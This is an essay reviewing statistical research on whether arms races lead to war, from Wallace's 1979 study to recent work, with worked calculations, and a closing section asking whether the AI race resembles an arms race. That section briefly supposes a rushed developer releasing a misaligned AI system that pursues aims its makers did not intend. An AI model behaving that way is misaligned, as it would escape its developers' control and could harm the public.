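In *Arms Races and Escalation*, the political scientist Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. To decide which had followed an arms race, he fitted a curve to each power's military spending, which smooths out the jumps from one budget to the next, and used it to calculate how fast spending was rising before the dispute. He then multiplied the two powers' growth rates, expecting the product to be high only if both had been arming quickly at the same time.

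Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an "early warning indicator" and might play a central part in escalation. He also noted the implications for the public debate then under way over SALT II, the treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

Differences this large are rare in the study of war. If the figures were right, disputes that followed an arms race nearly always led to war, and major powers hardly ever fought each other without an arms race first. Other researchers soon checked the figures for errors.

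### Three objections to the index and the list

Multiplying the growth rates does not reliably separate races from one-sided build-ups. If two states each increase spending by 10 per cent a year, the product is 100. The product is also 100 if one increases spending by 25 per cent and the other by 4 per cent, although the second may be doing little more than replacing old equipment. Wallace's index could therefore count a build-up as a race when the other side had barely responded, which is the situation deterrence theorists expect to be dangerous.

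Critics also objected that Wallace had split disputes involving many states into separate pairs. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Britain, France and Russia, which makes six pairs. These pairs were hardly independent tests, since Britain fought Austria-Hungary mainly because of what their allies had done. Most of Wallace's evidence came from the world wars. He included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, although both had spent years arming for a world war already under way. Treating each world war as a single case is also a problem, because some of the pairs had been racing and others had not.

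The most basic problem was that nobody else could check the index, because Wallace did not publish the scores and Paul Diehl tried and failed to reproduce them. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the result came from one-sided build-ups and how much from the world wars.

### Diehl and Horn count again

Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 again. He counted an arms race only if the average growth of spending on both sides passed a threshold over a set period before the dispute, and he did not split disputes among several states into pairs. Only 3 of 12 disputes after an arms race ended in war, or 25 per cent, compared with 10 of 74 without one, or 14 per cent. Almost 77 per cent of the wars had no arms race before them. Separating the nineteenth century from the twentieth and allowing for one-sided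 build-ups made no difference, and Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation to war.

Some sources also give Diehl's results as 3 of 13 against 9 of 73. Those figures do not yield the percentages he gives, and they seem to come from reading his table with the rows and columns swapped. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

Mike Horn reanalysed the same disputes in 1984 using his own thresholds. According to *Literature Review*, he found that 9 of 15 disputes ended in war when he looked for arms races over the previous six years, and 6 of 13 when he looked over twelve. Diehl and Horn agreed that an arms race requires both sides to be arming, yet their rates of escalation to war ranged from 25 to 60 per cent. With so few arms races, moving three or four disputes across a threshold can change the result a great deal. Morrow judged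 that disputes after arms races do escalate more often than others, though not overwhelmingly.

The small numbers also weaken Diehl's negative conclusion. Three wars in 12 disputes are compatible with a true rate from about one in ten to one in two. Diehl had good evidence against a rate as high as Wallace's, but too few cases to rule out a moderate effect.

### Sample's retest and the chi-squared calculation

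In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by applying both Diehl's and Horn's rival measures to the different lists of disputes that earlier researchers had used. In one test, she applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes between major powers. War followed in 14 of the 53 disputes that came after an arms race and in 17 of the 204 that did not.

The usual way to judge whether such a difference could be an accident is the chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those one would expect if arms races and war were unrelated. Altogether 31 of the 257 disputes ended in war. If races made no difference, the same proportion should hold among the 53 disputes that followed one, which gives 53 × 31/257, or about 6.4 wars. Sample counted 14. For each of the four groups, one squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and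 divides by the expected count:

| Group of disputes | Observed | Expected if unrelated | (Observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race, war | 14 | 6.4 | 9.05 |
| Arms race, no war | 39 | 46.6 | 1.24 |
| No arms race, war | 17 | 24.6 | 2.35 |
| No arms race, no war | 187 | 179.4 | 0.32 |

The last column adds up to about 13. If arms races and war were unrelated, a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times. The conventional threshold is 3.84, which chance would exceed about one time in twenty. Most of the total comes from the top row, which had more than twice as many wars as expected.

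The same calculation on Diehl's table gives 1.06, and a total at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. But the total grows with the number of cases. If Diehl had found the same percentages in four times as many disputes, it would have been about 4.2, above the conventional limit. Sample and Diehl reached opposite conclusions, but they found almost the same rate of war after an arms race, 26 and 25 per cent respectively. Their results differed mainly in the number of arms races and in how often disputes without one led to war.

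The test also treats each dispute as independent evidence. Five disputes between the same two rivals in ten years are not fully independent, so the figure of one in 3,000 makes the result look firmer than it is. The test cannot show why arms races and war go together.

Sample found a positive and significant association whichever measure or list she used. Removing the disputed world war pairs changed the result only slightly, and in the opposite direction to the one critics had assumed. The association therefore does not depend on those pairs, although they may still have inflated Wallace's figures.

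She then allowed for a delay, and found that many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without a war were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. The Moroccan crisis of 1911 shows how this can happen. It ended peacefully, so on its own it counts as a dispute without a war, but France and Germany were at war three years later. Allowing for a delay makes sense if arms races are an underlying cause of war, because war need not then follow in the next dispute. But it also makes a link between arms races and war easier to find, because hostile states have more chances to fight in five years than in one crisis. A fair comparison must therefore allow the same five years for disputes that no arms race preceded.

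### Miller's larger list and the four results together

The political scientist Steven Miller's *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* (2025) uses newer data on 2,324 confrontations between pairs of strategic rivals, including many minor states. It records a build-up when both rivals increased their military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for at least three years, and historical evidence suggests that the two increases were connected. Miller took most of this definition from Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), which listed arms races independently of disputes.

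Miller also removed cases in which the supposed race was really a war, such as China and Japan from 1940 to 1944. He dropped Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s because he found only one year of build-up on the Somali side. These exclusions address two of the objections to Wallace, but they also depend on Miller's judgement. He made the data set for teaching and regards the measure of build-ups as unfinished.

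Miller counted a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died in fighting between the two states. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up, 20 became wars, compared with 180 of the other 2,229. His chi-squared statistic was 17.9, even with a correction that makes the test more cautious.

| Study | Disputes studied | War after an arms race | War without one | Wars with no race before them |
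|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Diehl | Major powers, 1816–1970 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | Major powers | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
| Miller | Pairs of strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

The association shrank because researchers stopped counting one-sided build-ups and wartime mobilisations as arms races, and stopped relying so heavily on the pairs of states in the world wars. The rate of war after a race fell from 82 per cent in Wallace's study to between 21 and 26 per cent in the other three. War was still more common after the remaining races than without them, and in Sample's and Miller's data the rate was roughly three times that for other disputes. The two largest counts agree quite closely, even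 though they cover different kinds of states and define arms races and disputes differently.

In all of these studies except Wallace's and the six-year version of Horn's, most disputes after an arms race did not lead directly to war. A government in a dispute during an arms race has good reason to worry, but on these figures the dispute will probably end without a war. None of the studies found the lower rate of escalation after arms races that we would expect if matched build-ups made governments more careful in a crisis.

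Many wars also began without an arms race. Richardson had earlier found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some. In Miller's data, 90 per cent of the wars had no mutual build-up before them. An arms race is therefore not necessary for war in general, although it could still have been necessary for a particular war such as that of 1914.

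By a rough calculation, arms races could account for at most about 10 of Sample's 31 wars. If the disputes after a race in her table had escalated only as often as the others, they would have led to between four and five wars instead of 14. The same calculation for Miller gives about 12 of 200. Both figures assume that races caused the whole difference in escalation, though some of it may come from the hostility that led the two states to arm. But the counts give every war the same weight. If an arms race was one of the causes of the First World War, it contributed to far more deaths than a share of 12 in 200 would suggest.

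### Major powers, minor states and the years after 1945

Early researchers studied major powers because the data on them were best. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers also needed better theory and tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, then extended the work to all militarised disputes, separating disputes between major states, disputes between minor states, and mixed disputes between a major and a minor state.

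Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major states and in disputes between two minor states, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. One possible reason is that a minor state can seldom race against a major one. If both are arming, the major state is probably arming against someone else, so the two build-ups are more likely to coincide by chance. If so, the finding supports the idea that build-ups matter because the two sides aim them at each other.

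Sample also found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes in virtually all circumstances. This agrees with Vasquez's view that most wars between neighbours begin over land. Researchers therefore have to compare territorial disputes that involve arms races with territorial disputes that don't, because the danger that seems to come from an arms race may come mainly from the dispute over territory.

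Sample found no tendency for build-ups to lead to war between major states after the Second World War, and the patterns for the other two groups of disputes also differed substantially from those before it. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, since they make war between major powers so destructive that a change in the military balance matters less. Sample had already considered them, along with territory, the burden of defence spending and the distribution of power, in *Military buildups, war, and realpolitik* (1998).

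However, major powers have hardly fought one another since 1945. With so few wars, no condition can show much of an association with war, and researchers cannot tell whether arms races became harmless or something else prevented war regardless of them. Sample argued against looking for a single theory and thought an adequate explanation would have to combine real threats, the psychology of decision-makers and the ideas about war that states come to share.

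The change after 1945 makes the older counts a poor basis for predictions about great powers today. Sample's 26 per cent is an average across periods that she later found to differ. Applying it to a dispute between two nuclear powers would probably exaggerate the danger of war, though too few decades have passed since 1945 to tell by how much.

### What the spending figures measure

These researchers all had to infer arms races from numbers, chiefly military budgets. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2023), in *Breaking the Stalemate*, therefore distinguish an arms race from a mutual military build-up, in which both states arm at the same time but not necessarily because of each other. Two neighbours may both raise spending because a new weapon has made their old ones obsolete, or because each fears a third country.

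Budget totals can also hide a race in one service, such as Britain's at sea, when spending on the other is flat. Thresholds cause similar problems. In Richardson's figures, the combined budget of the two continental alliances grew by more than 8 per cent only in 1912 and 1913. If applied to that total, a rule requiring three successive years of 8 per cent growth would miss a well-known land arms race unless it included the spending of 1914, part of which paid for the war itself. Miller avoids this partly by looking at pairs of states and at numbers of soldiers as well as money, and his data include races before the First World War.

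Nioutsikos and colleagues propose a more flexible measure. They divide the history of a pair of states into periods of greater and lesser rivalry, calculate each state's average spending growth within each period, and look for times when both states' spending grew faster than their own average. They use separate averages because normal spending is higher between bitter enemies than between cautious neighbours. They accept that no such measure can show why governments were arming, and that historians have to find this out from the records.

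Their example is the naval rivalry between Greece and the Ottoman Empire. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans set out to acquire two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered ships in reply, but the Ottoman ones were due to arrive first. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the officer Ioannis Metaxas began seriously exploring a preventive war before the balance shifted. A count based on spending might record the build-up, but it would miss the Greek plans for war, which lapsed only because the First World War began and Britain seized the Ottoman ships in 1914.

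## Cause, symptom or shared origin

In Sample's table, war followed 26 per cent of the disputes that came after an arms race and 8 per cent of the others. This gap has three possible explanations. The races may have caused some of the wars. Governments may have armed because they already expected to fight, making the race a symptom of a war that was coming anyway. Or a long rivalry may have led two states first to arm and then to fight, giving the race and the war a common cause.

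A government deciding whether to arm needs to know which explanation is right. If arms races cause wars, holding back should make war less likely. If governments arm because they expect war, one that holds back will face the same war with fewer soldiers. If rivalry produces both the arming and the war, preventing war means settling the quarrel, and cutting the army budget will do little. De Coning and Sandvik (2025) write in *Preparing for the wrong war?*, an article on European rearmament, that sustained build-ups "statistically raise the risk of war", depending on other conditions. "Raise" implies that build-ups are a cause, but the counts of disputes show only that wars are more common after them.

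Crescenzi and Diehl pressed this point against Sample in 1998. A link between arms races and war is direct if the race itself brings on the war. It is indirect if the race leads to something else, such as more frequent crises, that then leads to war. It is spurious if a third factor causes both. A table with two variables cannot separate these possibilities, so Crescenzi and Diehl asked for tests that include several possible causes at once and follow pairs of states over time. In *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups* (1998), Sample called their discussion "generally well-reasoned" and had only a few concerns about their suggestions.

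### An arms race that changes nothing

An invented example shows how a common cause can make arms races appear to cause wars. Suppose that 25% of disputes between mature rivals, meaning pairs of states with many past confrontations, end in war, compared with 5% of disputes between other pairs, and that racing changes neither rate. Suppose also that mature rivals race much more often.

| Pairs of states | Arms race before the dispute? | Disputes | Wars | Share ending in war |
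|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature rivals | Yes | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Mature rivals | No | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Other pairs | Yes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Other pairs | No | 280 | 14 | 5% |
| All pairs together | Yes | 60 | 11 | 18% |
| All pairs together | No | 340 | 29 | 9% |

The race has no effect in either group, but it seems to double the risk of war when the groups are combined. This is because mature rivals, who fight often anyway, account for two-thirds of the disputes that follow a race but fewer than a fifth of other disputes.

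A chi-squared test cannot show whether rivalry explains the association. For the pooled figures the statistic is about 5.4, above the conventional threshold of 3.84, so a researcher would report a significant association. The association is real, and the test correctly indicates that chance is unlikely to explain it. Collecting more disputes of the same kind would only make the statistic larger. The researcher must first suspect that rivalry matters, then find a way to measure it, and then compare mature rivals only with mature rivals and other pairs only with other pairs.

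### The excess fraction

How much a common cause matters is easier to see with a measure called the excess fraction. It is the share of the risk of war after an arms race that would vanish without the race, if the association were wholly causal. If R₁ is the rate of war after a race and R₀ the rate without one, then

excess fraction = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

In Sample's table, R₁ is 14/53, or 26.4 per cent, and R₀ is 17/204, or 8.3 per cent. The excess fraction is therefore 18.1/26.4, or about 68 per cent, which is nearly 10 of the 14 wars. The same calculation gives 95 per cent for Wallace's figures and a little under half for Diehl's. It gives 53 per cent for the invented example, where the true figure is zero.

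The formula goes wrong because it uses R₀ to estimate how often the same disputes would have ended in war if the two sides had not been racing, which nobody can observe. Disputes without a race give a poor estimate if they are mostly between states that are less hostile to each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of Sample's 53 disputes that followed an arms race were between mature rivals, but only 60 of the 204 others were. Suppose also that 12 of the 17 wars without a race came from those 60 disputes and 5 from the remaining 144. Mature rivals would then go to war in 20 per cent of their disputes without a race, and other pairs in about 3.5 per cent. At those rates, the 53 disputes would have produced about 8.5 wars without a race (8 from the mature rivals and 0.5 from the rest). The races would account for about 5.5 of the 14 wars that followed them, and the excess fraction would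 fall from 68 to 40 per cent.

Only a strong common cause could explain the whole association between arms races and war. In Sample's table, war was 3.2 times as common after a race. Even if only mature rivals ever went to war, the two rates of war would differ only as much as the share of mature rivals did. To explain the whole gap, mature rivals would therefore have to be at least 3.2 times as common among disputes that followed a race as among other disputes. They would also have to go to war at least 3.2 times as often as other pairs. In the illustration they are 2.6 times as common (75 per cent against 29 per cent), so rivalry could not explain the whole gap however often rivals went to war. Two common causes together, such as an old rivalry and a dispute over land, could explain it even if each were weaker.

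The excess fraction also has a limitation separate from common causes. It includes only wars that would never have happened without an arms race, so it leaves out wars that would have happened later anyway. If a race brings a war forward by five years, a comparison over a long enough period will show no excess. This matters for 1914 because the best evidence about the land arms race concerns the timing of the war.

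### Arming for an expected war

An arms buildup that comes before a war did not necessarily cause it, because states also arm for wars they already expect. If Fischer was right about the German army laws, for example, a smaller law might have changed the outcome of the war more than its likelihood.

This reading is most convincing for the last months before a war. A government that expects to fight within weeks calls up reservists and buys shells rather than ordering battleships that take three years to build. A measure of arming that runs right up to the outbreak will include much of this late preparation. Richardson's first statistical comparison, of 15 countries in the First World War, used only the three years before the war, a period too short to separate spending that anticipated the war from spending that helped cause it. He found no significant association anyway.

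The second reading is less convincing over longer periods, because a government's expectation of war depends partly on what its rival is building. Moltke thought war was inevitable and wanted a larger army, but he thought so partly because Russia and France were enlarging theirs. If one side's arming makes the other expect war, and that expectation leads to more arming, the second reading describes a step in the spiral rather than an alternative to it.

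### Military spending since 1948

In *Military Spending and War* (2025), the economists Benmelech and Monteiro compare military spending with armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. If governments spend more when they expect a fight, conflict will tend to follow spending even where the spending had no effect. This anticipation makes spending look more dangerous than it is, so Benmelech and Monteiro treat their estimates as upper limits on any harm it does.

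They mainly compare each country with itself in other years, allowing for whether it was already in conflict the year before and for changes that affected the whole world in a given year. The average yearly change in a country's spending, up or down, is 12 per cent. In the raw data, when spending rises by that much, the chance of conflict in the same year is 1.9 per cent higher than average. After the adjustments for country and year, the figure drops to 0.18 per cent, which is effectively zero. They find no increase over the next two or three years either. Ten years later, conflict is about 2 per cent less likely than usual. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26 per cent of years, so this is a fall of only about half a percentage point.

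If military spending usually provoked conflict within a year or two, an estimate that errs on the high side should have shown it. The study is therefore good evidence against the general claim that arming soon causes fighting.

Benmelech and Monteiro's study is much weaker evidence about arms races, since it measures military spending, which a country can increase without any rival in mind. Richer countries have larger military budgets, and national income and income per head account for 81 per cent of the variation in spending in the data. Most of the conflicts are also civil wars. Countries were fighting an internal conflict in 24 per cent of years and another state in 3 per cent. When Benmelech and Monteiro separate the two, the long-run decline appears only in conflicts between a government and an armed group such as rebels, and they find no discernible effect on conflict between states.

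The analysis of pairs of countries is closer to the question about arms races. Its data include at most 61 conflicts, 50 of them between states, and only 40 if one counts just the cases in which the two countries fought each other directly. A rise in the pair's spending has no significant effect on direct conflict at any point over twenty years. If the definition of conflict also covers cases in which one country supported the other's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in spending is associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the chance of conflict ten years later.

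But "the pair's spending" is the sum of the two budgets. It can rise by the same amount whether both countries arm or only one does, so it cannot distinguish a race from a one-sided build-up. Wallace's index had the same fault. The main analysis also leaves out every pair that never came into conflict between 1948 and 2023. This sensibly excludes pairs like Nigeria and Chile, which no one expects to fight whatever they spend, but it also excludes any hostile pair that deterrence kept at peace throughout.

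The period also matters. The data begin after the Second World War, so they exclude all the years in which Sample found a link between build-ups and war among major powers. When Benmelech and Monteiro add the years one at a time, the estimated short-run effect is positive in every period that ends before 1997, and it declines gradually from the 1970s. Someone using the same method in 1990 might have concluded that military spending was mildly dangerous.

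Alliances are another possible source of error. A country that joins one may have to spend more and may also be safer because its allies will defend it. That would make spending look more protective than it is, and the estimate would no longer be an upper limit. Unmeasured influences would have to be 1.5 to 2 times as strong as the measured ones to cancel the long-run decline, which is unlikely according to the paper.

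The link between arming and war also seems to depend on who is arming. A 12 per cent rise in military spending is associated with a 3.6 per cent lower chance of conflict in the long run in the more democratic half of countries, and a 0.84 per cent higher chance in the less democratic half. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that autocracies more often arm in order to attack. They also find that each 12 per cent of extra spending by the countries fighting a war goes with about 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year. Larger arsenals may therefore make a war deadlier even where they have little effect on whether it happens.

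### Arms races inside enduring rivalries

In an enduring rivalry, two states confront each other repeatedly over many years. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and count only 63 as enduring, including those between India and Pakistan and between the United States and the Soviet Union. If most arms races take place within this small group, any list of disputes will mix enduring rivals with very different pairs of states, as in the invented example.

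Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, tested this possibility for 1816 to 2000, using Diehl's measure of arms races and accounting for when in a rivalry each race occurred. The races clustered in enduring rivalries, which supports the idea of a shared origin. But rivalry did not explain everything. A race made war more likely in the later phases of a rivalry, once the two states had been through many disputes and the rivalry was "locked in", but not in the early phases.

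The finding fits the steps-to-war theory, in which each threat or build-up matters more because of those that came before. A government may see its neighbour's new regiments as routine early in a rivalry, but after ten confrontations it is likely to see them as preparation for war. A sceptic can still explain the finding without assuming that the arms race had any effect. Even an entrenched rivalry is more hostile in some decades than in others, and if the two states arm in the more hostile ones, the race may only coincide with the years when they were already most likely to fight.

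Sample reached a somewhat different result in 2012, after separating disputes between rivals from disputes between other states and trying three definitions of rivalry. Build-ups were associated with escalation to war in both groups, so the association did not seem to depend on rivalry. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, this independent association holds before 1946. The two studies agree that among long-standing rivals, a race goes with a higher chance of war than rivalry alone would predict, but they disagree about other states. The count of 2,324 confrontations, all between strategic rivals, is consistent with this agreement, since war was more than twice as common after a mutual build-up.

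All these results depend on how researchers decide who is a rival. Nioutsikos and colleagues describe two main methods. Diehl and Goertz rely on observed behaviour, including how often two states have disputes. Anyone can repeat this method, but because it counts disputes, using it to explain why they occur would be circular. It can help explain only which disputes become wars. William Thompson and his colleagues judge from historical evidence whether leaders saw the other state as an enemy. Researchers can use their list to study why disputes occur, though others cannot easily reproduce it.

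Thompson lists Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey, as continuous rivals from 1827 to 1930. That label cannot explain why they competed for dreadnoughts in 1912 and not in 1890. If rivalry causes both arms races and wars, changes in its intensity must explain when they happen, and researchers have to measure that intensity without using the arming itself as evidence.

Rider's later paper *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) examines why rivals start racing. Rider reasons that because racing is expensive, two states that merely feel threatened should prefer to settle their disagreement first. He proposes that states race because they are uncertain about each other and use the race to learn more. In his tests, races were most likely when something important was at stake and the two sides were uncertain.

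Theorists of war list much the same conditions. Fearon traces wars partly to what each side does not know about the other, and Vasquez traces them to disputes over land, which is usually a valuable stake. The shared origin is therefore more specific than general hostility. If a race reveals how strong and determined each side is, it could also remove one reason for fighting, and some races would then prevent wars.

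### Disputes that never happened

The dispute tables leave out arms races that never led to a dispute, so they cannot show wars prevented in this way. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from filtering cases by something related to the outcome.

The bias from studying only disputes can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. For example, 100 quarrels between states that are not racing might all become militarised disputes, 20 of them grave and 80 minor. If half of the grave disputes and one in twenty of the minor ones end in war, there are 14 wars. If the same quarrels arose between racing states, the danger might persuade governments to drop 10 of the grave ones and 60 of the minor ones. At the same rates, the remaining 30 disputes would produce 6 wars. Someone who looked only at the disputes would find that 20 per cent ended in war after a race and 14 per cent without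 one, and would conclude that races are dangerous, even though they prevented 8 of the 14 wars.

Gibler and colleagues designed their 2005 study to deal with this. They identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute followed. They then tested whether rivals had fewer disputes while racing, as deterrence theory predicts, and whether the disputes they did have were more likely to end in war. They found that rivals were more likely to have disputes during a race and more likely to go to war. The imaginary case above requires races to make disputes rarer, so it does not fit these rivals.

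To test whether hostility between the two states explained both the races and the wars, they also used a selection model, which estimates together what makes a pair of rivals have a dispute and what makes a dispute become a war. The model allows for hidden influences that affect both steps. The races were still associated with disputes and war, and did not contribute to deterrence.

This is the strongest statistical evidence against the view that matched build-ups keep the peace. It is less decisive about whether races and wars share an origin. A selection model can correct for how disputes enter the list, but if hostility rises in particular years and leads two governments to arm, quarrel and fight, the race will still appear to predict the quarrels and the fighting. The study also confirms that most wars happen without a race beforehand. Only 13 of the 79 interstate wars in the period followed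 one. Of the 174 pairs of strategic rivals, 25 had a race before a war, which is more than 13 because a single war can involve several pairs.

### A product of rivalry that adds to the danger

The three readings are compatible. A rivalry can lead two states to arm, and their weapons can then make war more likely than the rivalry alone would. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that research on rivalry has moved towards this position, treating arms races as a secondary but still important cause of war. Senese and Vasquez likewise found that races before the nuclear age had a strong effect on escalation that alliances and the other steps to war did not explain.

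If arms races help create rivalries, comparing mature rivals only with other mature rivals, the usual way to control for a common cause, can hide a real effect. Suppose that half of the 40 disputes between mature rivals that followed a race were between states that had become mature rivals only because the race led to repeated confrontations. Without the race, those 20 disputes would have escalated at the rate for ordinary pairs, producing 1 war instead of 5. The race would then be responsible for 4 of the 11 wars that followed a race, or 36 per cent. The comparison would still show no effect, because it treats the rivalry as if it existed before the race.

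The finding that arms races are associated with more frequent disputes makes this a serious possibility, particularly for any measure of rivalry that counts past disputes. It also means the 68 per cent from Sample's table is not a strict upper limit on the influence of arms races. If a race doubled the number of disputes between two states without changing the share that escalated, it would double the number of wars, but a table of escalation rates would not show the increase.

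Statistics alone are unlikely to settle how much an arms race adds to the risk of war, because governments do not start arms races at random and nobody can rerun the same rivalry without one. Historians can sometimes trace the steps in a single case. Greece and the Ottoman Empire had been enemies for generations when they ordered their dreadnoughts, so their rivalry clearly produced that race. But the delivery dates gave Greece a new reason to attack before the Ottoman ships arrived.

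The German evidence from July 1914 is similar. Bethmann Hollweg's fear of Russia had older sources than the Russian army programme, but hostility alone would have given him no reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1920. His remarks to Riezler about the Russian railways show that the arms race had become one of his reasons, even if not a necessary one, so it was more than a symptom of the rivalry.

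## Whether an AI race works like an arms race

The evidence that arms races add to the danger of war is based on military budgets, warships and soldiers. In an AI race, companies or states compete to build or deploy advanced AI first, using computer chips, software and mostly private money. Whether the evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of race are and on the type of catastrophe being considered. Two states could go to war over who leads in AI, or a developer in a hurry could release a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, without any government choosing war.

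### Whether the studies would have counted it

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race as Wallace defined one. Wallace considered growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year normal, and expected more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25, in an arms race. Scharre accepts that the two countries are comparable rivals whose defence policies depend on each other, but finds that they do not meet the spending criterion. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

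This argument is weaker than it looks, because Wallace's test measures growth in military spending, while 0.7 per cent is AI's share of the defence budget. Doubling the Pentagon's spending on AI research in a single year would have increased the whole budget by only 0.7 per cent. In 2021 a federal commission on AI recommended a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On Scharre's figure, even that would have added less than 3 per cent to the budget. A test based on total military spending could hardly detect a race in military AI, just as it can miss a race between two navies. But Scharre is right that the arms-race studies would not have counted this competition as an arms race based on its AI spending.

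Others object to the word "arms". James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, traces the idea of an arms race to the naval competition before the First World War, when anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships. AI has no comparable unit to count, and most of the competitors are companies seeking profit. The German article *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) proposes the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because the technology has so many uses, but they accept that it could include one in military applications.

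Charles Ferguson (2026) has the military part in mind in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. He expects a country's military power to depend on how many drones it can build and how good the AI controlling them is. He reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. One can count drones much as Lloyd George's colleagues counted dreadnoughts. If the United States and China both began mass-producing them in response to each other, they would be in an arms race in the ordinary sense, though Ferguson complains that the United States has barely started.

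The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. Separating them is more useful than applying a single label, because companies and states want different things and could cause different disasters. Spending is also very uneven between the two races. Ferguson uses forecasts that four American companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, which is abnormal growth by any threshold. But as Scharre said of the smaller private investments of 2020, most of this money does not buy weapons.

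### What people do when they believe in a race

Some critics worry less about whether the label is accurate than about what governments do once they accept it. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl describe two races in which the United States had little real competition. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles and pressed for a crash programme. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about forty American ones. Earlier, scientists had joined the atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start, given what they knew, but that better intelligence might have changed how they continued.

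They expect more mistakes of this kind with AI, because progress in software is hard to verify and easy to fake. By contrast, the Admiralty's informant in 1909 could check on a ship by walking out on the ice and looking at its keel.

Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warn that talk of an AI arms race can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding argues that it encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. Lawrence Freedman points out that domestic pressures can keep states in a competition as firmly as real strategic need can, a description that fits Tirpitz's navy laws well. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the US–China race for dominance largely a fiction and describing the real race as one between companies, most of them American.

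A belief can only be self-fulfilling if people act on it. Some American politicians clearly use this one to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". It is harder to show that Congress would have regulated AI if nobody had mentioned China, since AI companies had their own reasons to oppose rules.

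### War over an AI lead

If states fight over AI, the evidence on arms races applies directly. Niall Ferguson thinks such a war is closer than most experts assume. China lacks the most advanced chips, and its leader, Xi Jinping, might reasonably suspect that the United States will use its lead to launch a crippling cyberattack. On this reasoning, the risk grows the longer Xi waits, and his obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company which makes the chips that give the United States its advantage.

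In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson dismissed the naval race as a cause because Britain had won it, but on China he argues almost the reverse, that the danger comes from the side that is losing. The newer argument is better, but his evidence about Xi's thinking is thin. He infers what Xi thinks from China's position and from an article in which the head of State Security calls for more work on preventing risks from new technology, whereas historians of 1914 have the German chancellor's own remarks about Russian railways.

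Ferguson draws his parallels from the Cold War, and a paper from OpenAI also suggests that the early Cold War is perhaps the closest analogue. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union did not start a war to break that monopoly, which counts somewhat against his forecast. He attributes that to American self-restraint, though, and sees less of it today. His scenario resembles 1914 more, because it depends on a government believing that waiting is dangerous.

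Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also worry that both sides in a crisis might expect to win, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles.

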